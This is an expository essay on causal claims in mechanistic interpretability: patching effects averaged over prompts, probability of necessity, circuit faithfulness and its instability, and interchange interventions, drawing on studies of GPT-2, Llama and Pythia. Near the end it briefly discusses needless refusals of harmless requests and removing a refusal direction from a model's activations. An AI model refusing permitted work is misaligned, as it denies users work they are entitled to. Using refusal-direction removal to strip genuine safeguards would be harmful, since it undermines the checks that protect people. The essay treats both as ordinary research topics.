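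Unanimity is easier to check in networks than in people, but it is also very fragile. Dupré complains that a controlled experiment measures only an average, so someone who requires unanimity would learn almost nothing from it. That complaint doesn't apply to patching, because the experimenter sees the effect on each prompt before averaging. But a single prompt with an effect of −0.01 would stop a head from being a unanimous cause, even if its effect were positive on a million others. Few claims about the functions of real heads would meet this standard.

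Eells pointed out a different weakness of the average. Suppose that smoking prevents heart attacks in people who exercise and causes them in people who don't. Whether smoking causes heart attacks on average then depends on how many people exercise. Dupré accepts this and doesn't find it strange, because how much people exercise is as much a fact about them as their biochemistry.

It is harder to accept for a network. Suppose that head C's effect is 2 on sentences with one wording and −1/3 on sentences with another. If p is the share of prompts with the first wording, the average effect is:

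2p − (1 − p)/3

Head C's average effect is positive only if p is more than 1/7. It is 0.6 when p is 0.4 and −0.1 when p is 0.1. A researcher doesn't determine how many people in a population exercise, but the author of a set of templates chooses its mix of wordings. The sign of the average effect therefore depends partly on the author's choices, unless the prompts come from a source of independent interest, such as the text that users send.

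According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), Eells and Dupré disagree mainly about how to use the word "cause", since they agree about which factors are causally relevant. Eells even proposed the average difference as a measure, calling it "Average Degree of Causal Significance" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*). A researcher who reports that a head has an average effect of 0.6, helps on four prompts in ten and hurts on six has provided the information that both philosophers' views call for.

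### How often the patch changes the answer

None of the four standards tells us how often the head caused the right answer. Judea Pearl defined a quantity that does. The probability of necessity is the probability that an effect would not have happened without its cause, given that both did happen. For a head and a fixed contrast rule, it is:

probability of necessity = (right answers that the patch turns wrong) / (all right answers)

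An answer counts as right here if the model ranks the correct name above the wrong one. Whenever the patch reverses that ranking, the head's activation was a but-for cause of the right answer on that prompt. The numerator therefore counts true claims of actual causation, each about a single prompt, and the fraction describes the whole set of prompts.

The average effect does not determine this fraction. Suppose the right name has the same lead on all ten prompts before patching. The table shows each head's probability of necessity for four values of this lead.

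| Lead before patching | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head A is a but-for cause of every right answer when the lead is 0.5, but of none when the lead is 0.8. Removing the head lowers the lead by only 0.6, so a lead of 0.8 still leaves the right name ahead. Head C has the lowest score in the first row and the highest in the third, although its effects are the same in every row.

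A change in accuracy is not a substitute either, because it is also an average. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 prompts, and a patch turns ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, but the probability of necessity is 10/90, or about 11%.

In medicine, researchers usually can't calculate the probability of necessity. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients recover with a drug and 20 of every 100 recover without it. If those 20 would also recover with the drug, then 30 of the 50 recoveries, or 60%, depended on it. But the drug might instead prevent those 20 from recovering and cure 50 others, in which case every recovery depended on it. The trial results are consistent with any figure between 60% and 100%. With a network, the experimenter can run each prompt with and without the patch and count how many of the outcomes depended on it.

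The average effect over a set of prompts is on the second rung of Pearl's ladder, where Joshi and colleagues place the evidence from patching, while the probability of necessity is on the third.

Pearl also defined a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the effect in cases where neither occurred. Denoising similarly measures how often copying the head's clean activation into contrast runs where "Mary" loses makes "Mary" win.

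The probability of necessity misses any cause that has a backup, so a name mover with a reliable backup scores 0. An experimenter can correct for this by freezing the backup at its clean value and counting again. The result is the share of right answers for which the name mover is an actual cause under this particular witness, the frozen backup.

### Circuits that work only on average

Averages also hide variation in tests of whole circuits. Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the percentage of the model's logit difference that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their name-task circuit.

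Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test on GPT-2 small with small changes. The score went up when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. It went down when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of a mean, and when they ablated heads at every word position instead of keeping to the positions in the circuit. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which used connections at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%. Scores were also higher when the recipient's name came second than when it came first.

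The order of the arithmetic also affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model has a lead of 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit alone has leads of 3.6 and 0.3. Averaging the leads and then dividing gives 1.95/2.05, or about 95%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (90% + 300%)/2 = 195%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and the circuit's score was substantially higher when Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first.

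Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely across prompts. For some versions of the test, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and the circuit scored in the tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. A circuit that scored 170% on half the prompts and 4% on the rest would also average 87%, without reproducing the model's behaviour on any of them. Miller and colleagues conclude that Wang and colleagues' circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

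Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of this spread is harmless. They measured a circuit's error as the gap between its behaviour and the full model's, relative to the size of the full model's response. In a test of whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, most prompts with the same template had small errors, but one had an error 20 times the response. Averaging over other prompts could not have caused this, because they had traced a separate circuit for each prompt. On one prompt, the error was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit.

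The extreme errors came from prompts on which the full model barely responded to the difference between the clean and contrast prompts. They were so large mostly because the error was divided by that response, which was close to zero. When Wu and colleagues stopped dividing by the response, the error tended to be larger on prompts with a strong response. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks.

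They also offer a reason why circuits cover a smaller share of a weak response. When a response is stronger, the most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly more. In a made-up example, the important connections contribute 9 and the minor ones 1 on a strong prompt, so a circuit of the important ones covers 90% of the response. On a weak prompt the contributions are 1 and 0.8, and the same circuit covers only 56%.

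This convincingly explains the scores of tens of thousands of percent. It explains less about the middle half of the scores, which by definition excludes the extremes. A small absolute error also matters if we care about which name gets the higher logit. If the model favours "Mary" by 0.1 logits and the circuit favours "John" by 0.1, the error is only 0.2 logits, but the circuit gives the opposite answer. In the test on the name task, the denominator is the model's lead for one name over the other, so the percentages are unstable on the same prompts where a small error is most likely to change the answer.

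### Different circuits for different prompts

Different prompts might use different circuits. Most methods for finding circuits score every connection on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. If two connections each score 1 on a different half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, both average 0.5 and may end up in the same circuit, although no prompt uses both. If a connection scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0 and these methods drop it.

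In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks to show how easily this can happen. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of connections. Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit matches the full model and 0 when it does no better than a model with every connection ablated.

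| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit was useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit was useless for addition, but the circuit from the mixed prompts was good at both. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism.

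Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the subject matter or the complexity, for example by using three people instead of two in the name task. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

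On the name task, the figures were 3, 14 and 4. On the task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs worked both ways, so a change of surface form doesn't always change the circuit. A pair that works only one way is hard to interpret, because one variant's mechanism might contain the other's or the two might only overlap.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division by tracing a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the prompts about subjects and verbs fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group shared many connections, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. They report that circuits for these prompts also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, as did circuits in both models for the name task and for a task about completing a range of years.

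They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since a task has countless possible wordings. In one case, they found a circuit on one prompt and patched it on another. The patch should have made the model prefer plural verbs, but the model came to prefer singular ones. They also tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained to use few connections, hoping that these models would have to use one circuit for every wording. As the models became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, which may mean only that sparser models reuse the same parts for several purposes.

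Franco and colleagues, whose finding about head 9.9 and the order of the names appeared earlier, reached a similar result without patching or contrast prompts. Their method traces a circuit from a single ordinary run. It begins with the components that contribute directly to the right name's score. Whenever one of these is an attention head, the method asks why the head attended to a particular word:

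1. Split the head's input into the contributions of earlier components, and split each contribution into directions that the head can read.
2. Estimate how much each piece raised the head's attention to that word, relative to the other words.
3. Remove the pieces in order of importance until the attention falls below a threshold.
4. Add the components that wrote those pieces to the circuit, and repeat the procedure for each attention head among them.

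The prompts covered both orders of the names and 15 different wordings, and Franco and colleagues traced circuits only for the prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits and grouped the circuits with a clustering algorithm. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they split into more, smaller groups that followed the wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they split first by the order of the names and then by language. These matches are notable because the algorithm had no information about order, wording or language.

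These circuits explain why heads attended where they did. A piece belongs to the circuit if removing it would have changed a head's attention, even if the model would still have produced the right name. Dependence is not always transitive, so a component in the circuit for a prompt may not be a cause of the answer to that prompt. When the method finds a piece written by an MLP block, it also doesn't trace what made the block write it. The clusters are therefore good evidence that GPT-2 small finds the right name in different ways, but weaker evidence about which components caused each answer.

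### How much of the variation comes from the method?

Even if all these results are correct, the network may not work differently on different prompts. The variation might instead come from the method for finding circuits, the threshold, or the choice of prompts.

Thresholds are the easiest to check. If the cut-off is 0.1, a connection that scores 0.11 on one prompt and 0.09 on another appears in only one of the two circuits, although the network did nearly the same thing both times. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a comparison of two models on the name task similarly depends on how faithful a circuit must be. At 70% faithfulness, a model with standard training needs 512 connections, and one with adversarial training needs 1,000. At 85% both need 1,000. At 95% the standard model needs 16,000 and the other only 2,000. The study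 doesn't call anything below 85% a circuit, which avoids the reversal, but the ratio between the two sizes still changes from 1 at 85% to 8 at 95%.

Franco and colleagues also rely on a threshold, which they set by a rule of thumb. An earlier version of their method produced circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small that averaged 639 connections instead of 154. An arbitrary threshold would not by itself sort prompts by the order of their names, but at worst it could turn a slight but systematic difference between the two orders into the presence or absence of a connection. This is less likely because the signals that reach head 9.9 in the two typical circuits point in roughly opposite directions.

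The scoring method is another source of variation. Patching every connection takes a long time, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the contrast prompt to the clean prompt in small steps, averages the gradients across those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues proposed instead multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step.

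For example, suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 4 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 3 in the second.

EAP-IG: 4 × (1 + 3)/2 = 8

New method: (1 × 0) + (3 × 4) = 12

If the gradient is constant within each step, the activation actually changed the output by 12. To test whether this matters, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit from each set, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, keeping templates separate. The four circuits overlapped at least as much under the new method as under EAP-IG, and often more. So some of the instability that earlier researchers reported was noise from the scoring method.

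Noise can't easily explain the differences between templates, though. If the scores were mostly noise, circuits for prompts with the same template would differ about as much as circuits for prompts with different templates. In GPT-2 small, circuits had much in common within each group of templates and almost nothing in common between groups.

Rai and colleagues took two precautions against the same objection. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if its score fell by more than it varied when they resampled the test prompts. They also tested a method meant to sort prompts by mechanism, which groups prompts with similar connection scores and finds a circuit for each group, against random grouping. On the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had both failed to transfer, the method found a clear division of labour between the new circuits in four pairs and a weaker one in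 a fifth, while random grouping found a division in two. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random. The evidence for separate mechanisms is therefore good for a few pairs of variants and ambiguous for most of the rest.

A narrow error bar around an average effect doesn't mean that the effect is similar on every prompt. In the invented example, head C's effects have a standard deviation of about 1.14, so the standard error of the average would be about 0.11 with 100 random prompts of that kind and about 0.01 with 10,000. More prompts would make us more certain that the average is 0.6, but head C would still help on four prompts in ten and hurt on the other six.

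Exact patching of one component avoids most of these problems because it needs no gradients or threshold, and repeating it gives the same number. The result can still vary with the contrast prompt, and each clean prompt usually has only one. Suppose a head's effect is 0.2 on one prompt and 1.0 on another. The head might do more on the second prompt. Or its effect on both prompts might be 0.2 with one set of replacement names and 1.0 with another, and the experimenter used a different set for each prompt. Patching each prompt with several contrast prompts would distinguish these cases. If the head does more on the second prompt, its effect will stay near 0.2 on the first and 1.0 on the second whichever names the experimenter uses.

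## What would show that a component performs a function?

Even a full list of per-prompt effects shows only how much a component matters, not what it computes. General claims about a component come in at least three strengths, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Invented example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency claim: the component often matters | Patching head 9.9 changes the answer on 40% of name-task sentences | Patches on a random sample from a stated set of prompts |
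| Conditional claim: the component matters whenever a stated condition holds | Patching head 9.9 changes the answer whenever the recipient's name comes second | Patches on many prompts that meet the condition, including likely exceptions |
| Function claim: the component computes a stated mapping from inputs to outputs | Head 9.9 outputs whichever name it attends to | A correct prediction of the output for many different inputs, and evidence that later layers use that output |

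A conditional claim is only worth testing if we can tell whether a prompt meets the condition without running the patch. For example, "Head 9.9 matters whenever the model relies on it" can't fail if patching the head is how we decide whether the model relies on it. An experimenter should also patch some prompts that don't meet the condition, because if the head matters just as often on those, the condition adds nothing to the claim.

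A function claim is the hardest to establish, but it doesn't imply actual or general causation. A backup head may copy whichever name it attends to, yet patching it changes nothing while the name mover heads are working. Conversely, a component could matter on every prompt only because it supplies a constant signal, as the neurons seem to do for Yavuz's questions about capital cities.

### Invariance, stability and role

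James Woodward describes two ways in which a causal relationship can be robust. It is invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on the variables it relates, and stable if it still holds when background conditions change. For example, the pull of a spring is proportional to how far we stretch it. This relationship is invariant over a range of lengths, but it breaks down if we overstretch the spring. It is stable if it holds in both a cold room and a warm one.

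Invariance and stability both come in degrees. The claim that head 9.9 copies names is more invariant the more names the head outputs when we make it attend to them. The claim is more stable the more it holds across changes in wording, subject matter or language, or after damage to other heads.

Woodward also distinguishes causes that resemble a radio's on/off switch, which only determines whether there is any sound, from causes that resemble its tuning dial, where each position brings in a different station. Replacing a head's activation with a mean treats the head as a switch, but a function claim describes a dial, so the evidence for it has to cover many settings. Wang and colleagues covered many settings by computing what each head would write for each name it might attend to.

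A component can compute a mapping without having a function. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps to explain how the circulatory system carries oxygen, so relative to that capacity the heart's function is to pump. Similarly, a head that copied names into a part of the running total that no later layer reads would compute a mapping but have no function in the name task. A function claim about head 9.9 therefore concerns the equation for the logit difference, Y := y(A, H), as well as the equation for the head.

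On this account, functions are relative to a capacity, so one head can have several functions. The negative name movers make GPT-2 small worse at choosing the right name, but they might still contribute to another capacity, such as avoiding overconfidence.

### Testing a mapping

A function claim is about the steps between input and output, so an explanation must do more than match the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this match in outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations.

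Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether the intermediate steps match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory. For the claim that head 9.9 copies the recipient's name, a test goes like this:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model. Here it has a variable N for the recipient's name, and the rule is answer := N.
2. Choose an alignment, which pairs each variable in the small model with some of the network's activations. Pair N with head 9.9's activation at the last word, and the answer with the network's top-scoring name. The small model leaves out all the other activations.
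3. Work out what each activation stands for by running both models on the same prompts. If N is "Mary" on a prompt, then the head's activation on that prompt stands for "Mary". If two prompts give the same activation but different values of N, the alignment has failed.
4. Pick a base prompt and a source prompt. Run the network on the base prompt with the head's activation from the source prompt, and run the small model on the base prompt with N from the source prompt. This is an interchange intervention. Check whether the two answers agree.
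5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts. The share of pairs on which the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

An interchange intervention changes the network in the same way as an ordinary activation patch, but it tests a hypothesis that predicts a particular output for each patch. Ordinary patching only measures whether the output changes.

Suppose the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table compares three hypothetical heads. One copies the recipient's name to the output. Another signals only whether the recipient was named first or second, and later layers look up the name in that position. The third has no effect on the output.

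| Source prompt | Head that copies the name | Head that signals the position | Head with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, Mary gave | John | John | Mary |
| John and Mary, John gave | Mary | John | Mary |
| Kelly and Jack, Jack gave | Kelly | Mary | Mary |
| Jack and Kelly, Jack gave | Kelly | John | Mary |
| Accuracy of the copying hypothesis | 4/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The source prompt with "Mary gave" is the usual contrast prompt for this sentence, but it can't distinguish copying a name from signalling a position, even if we test ten thousand pairs made the same way. The source prompts with Kelly and Jack distinguish the two because they contain a name that the base prompt lacks. The head with no effect still scores 1/4, since the copying hypothesis predicts no change when the source prompt has the same recipient. An accuracy score therefore needs to be compared with the score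 of a component that has no effect.

If we patch only head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6 and 10.0 still supply "Mary", so the model might still answer "Mary" even if head 9.9 copies names perfectly. We could instead pair N with all three name movers, but a good score would support a claim about the group, not about head 9.9.

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task small enough to test completely. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The small model has one variable per pair, which records whether that pair matches. With three possible shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. This gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for replacing each variable alone, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations for replacing both variables from separate sources. The network and the small model agreed on all of them.

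### From a middling score to a condition

Most accuracy scores for trained networks are less than perfect. Since the score is an average over pairs, a middling value could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere or exactly right under some condition. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for such a condition.

They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(P and Q) or R", with each of P, Q and R true half the time. They found a direction in the activations that scored about 0.78 as a representation of the final answer. They then linked two prompts if swapping the activation between them gave the predicted answer both ways, and looked for groups of prompts in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. In one group, P and Q were not both true for most prompts, so the answer equaled R. In most of the remaining prompts, P and Q were both true.

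The direction probably carried R, not the answer. The score fits this explanation. A direction that carried R exactly would give the predicted answer whenever R is true on the source prompt. When R is false there, it would do so only if "P and Q" has the same value on both prompts. With random pairs, the accuracy would be:

1/2 + 1/2 × (1/16 + 9/16) ≈ 0.81

Li and colleagues also trained classifiers that could tell which group a new prompt belonged to, so we can check their condition in advance. The direction stands in for the answer whenever P and Q are not both true. This conditional claim led to a better claim about the direction's function, that it carries R.

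### Prompts of different lengths

An alignment pairs a variable with an activation at a particular place, such as head 9.9's activation at the last word. Longer prompts have more places, so a researcher who compares prompts of different lengths has to decide which activations are values of the same variable, and the network's weights don't determine the answer. Matching activations by counting words from the start works only if every prompt follows the same template, because otherwise the ninth word may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another.

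The usual alternative is to match places by role. On the name task, Wang and colleagues used five roles: the recipient's name, the giver's first mention, the word after that, the giver's second mention, and the last word. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extended this to roles that can cover several words. For example, the subject is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another sentence. A connection's score for the subject is the sum of its scores over all the subject's words. They had a language model write and apply the labels. In two models and three tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour better for their size than circuits that ignored position.

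Ignoring position is also a choice of variable, since it treats a component as one thing at every word. Haklay and colleagues show that this can mislead. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a connection may raise the right name's lead at one word and lower it at another, so the two effects cancel when added. Preventing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, while using different prompts alone changed 3.9%.

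Adding up scores is enough to rank connections, but an interchange intervention copies activations, and one word's activation can't overwrite two words' activations entry by entry. An experimenter could use only the last word of each subject. The hypothesis then includes the claim that "Plague" in "Black Plague" plays the same role as "war". Swapping activations between the short and long prompts can test that claim.

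### What a sample of prompts can show

Nobody can test a function claim about a language model on every sentence. Suppose an experimenter draws 100 prompts at random and the hypothesis gives the right prediction on all of them. If it fails on a proportion q of all prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰

If 100 randomly sampled prompts produce no exceptions, we can say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up no more than about 3% of prompts, because if they were more common, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%. Testing 1,000 prompts with no exceptions lowers the limit to about 0.3%. No sample can lower it to zero, so random testing can never fully establish a claim that begins with "whenever".

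The limit also applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. If they came from 15 templates, it does not cover a sixteenth. Results likewise depend on the choice of interventions. In one experiment, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* measured how often a simplified model agreed with the original network after matching swaps of internal units. The estimates were between 94% and 99% when each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, but 67% when the chance was 50%.

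Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the experimenter fixed the number of prompts in advance. An experimenter who instead checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good will be overconfident. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. In a test of denoising on the name task, copying the clean activations of three name movers into contrast runs restored about 96% of the clean logit difference on average. It took 110 prompts to establish that the average was at least 90%, and 840 to establish at least 95%.

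Selection causes a similar problem. Suppose each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads does not fit a hypothesis on 3% of prompts. If a researcher tests each head on 100 prompts, about seven heads will show no exceptions by chance. Deliberately looking for counterexamples is a better test of a conditional claim, since one is enough to refute it.

### Components that matter for every task

Even if a component matters on nearly every prompt of a task, its function may have little to do with that task. A radio needs its power supply to play any station, but the power supply doesn't explain how the radio selects one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits have this problem.

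The study covered five models and six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the top-scoring 10% of components formed that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Consistency was measured by how much of each prompt's circuit was in the task's circuit. Specificity was tested by setting a circuit's activations to zero. Removing a circuit that is specific to its task should hurt performance on that task more than removing other tasks' circuits would. The study ran the whole procedure with each of two scoring methods, EAP-IG and the faster RelP.

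| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. There were exceptions to this pattern. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task did not change accuracy on that task.

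The circuit found for a task depended heavily on the scoring method. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

This is strong evidence against inferring that components are for the name task because they matter for it, but weaker evidence against function claims about single components. A head that copies whatever it attends to could be useful in many tasks and still compute one well-defined mapping. Li and Subramani also suggest that shared components might be reusable parts rather than a defect of the method. Setting a tenth of a model's components to zero is also a crude intervention, although Li and Subramani report the same conclusions when they replaced activations with means.

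### Mattering and generalising

Another question about stability is whether the components that drive a behaviour represent it in the same way across different kinds of prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied prompts that give examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and leave the last example for the model to finish. Earlier researchers had found that a few attention heads drive this behaviour. The sum of those heads' outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to a model's activations on another prompt can make the model apply the relation there.

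The experiment covered seven relations, such as antonyms and translation, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. This gave 1,050 prompts, which Opiełka and colleagues ran through two Llama and two Qwen models. They ranked the attention heads in two ways:

- **By causal effect.** They scrambled the examples in a prompt, inserted a head's average activation from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.
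- **By consistency across formats.** They measured whether a head's activations were more alike on prompts that shared a relation, whatever the format.

The two rankings never shared a top-five head, and they shared at most four of their top 20 in any model.

One prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Llama-3.1-70B gave the French word for "salty" a higher probability than the English antonym "sweet", which had a probability of 2%. A function vector built from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector built from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one built from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised that of an opening bracket. Opiełka and colleagues built similar vectors from the consistent heads, and these raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points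 for the English format, 54 for the French and 35 for the multiple-choice.

The causal heads still matter when the format changes, since patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones picked out the same heads. A frequency claim about them therefore holds across formats, but the claim that they output a signal for "antonym" does not. Their output seems closer to "antonym, in this format". The consistent heads' activations, by contrast, track the relation well, but patching these heads has little effect, and adding their vector helps only when the prompt already contains examples of the relation. They might detect the relation for other heads to act on, or they might be a backup. A stable activation pattern is therefore not enough to establish a function in Cummins's sense.

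### When several explanations fit

Perfect interchange accuracy doesn't always settle which mapping a network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 interpretations as a system of logic gates that were consistent with its activations.

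They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then requires either to be true. They found 159 ways to align these algorithms with the network that gave perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one.

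These are toy networks, and XOR has only four distinct inputs (apart from the noise added in training), so few tests could distinguish one explanation from another. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once also allowed fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

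Alignments can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment can be any function of the activations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses linear alignments partly for this reason. A good score is therefore better evidence when it comes from a simple alignment that the researcher chose in advance than from a complicated one trained to achieve that score.

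Someone who makes a function claim can respond by naming the rival hypotheses that the experiment excluded. In the example with Mary and John, the source prompts with new names exclude the hypothesis that the head signals a position. They don't exclude the hypothesis that the head copies any capitalised word. Excluding that would require prompts in which some capitalised words are not names.

### Claims tied to a purpose

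Another response is to ask less of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which it doesn't matter if several incompatible explanations fit, as long as they help us predict or control the network. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues, who suggest that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would be progress towards a goal they care about, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks.

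Frequency and conditional claims are enough when the purpose is narrow, and they are much easier to test than function claims. For example, an engineer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless requests needs to know whether removing a certain direction from its activations achieves this without bad side effects. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the direction is the only mechanism of refusal, or even whether it represents refusal.

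Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside that task. They note that edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone paraphrases the question, steering vectors can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and classifiers trained on activations can fail when the data change. Researchers making even a modest claim therefore need to state the conditions under which it should transfer to new prompts.

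The reply is right, but it doesn't require pragmatists to find a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that different purposes need different degrees of precision. To steer a model, researchers may need to find only the right group of dimensions, but to edit a single piece of knowledge they need to find the individual elements. Joshi and colleagues would also like theoretical guarantees about which variables a method recovers, but these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data that may not hold when people use the model.

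The engineer may only need to list the conditions and test them. If all the test requests were short and in English, the claim that removing the direction prevents needless refusals covers only short English requests. Running the same test on long conversations and on requests in other languages would show whether the engineer can drop either restriction.
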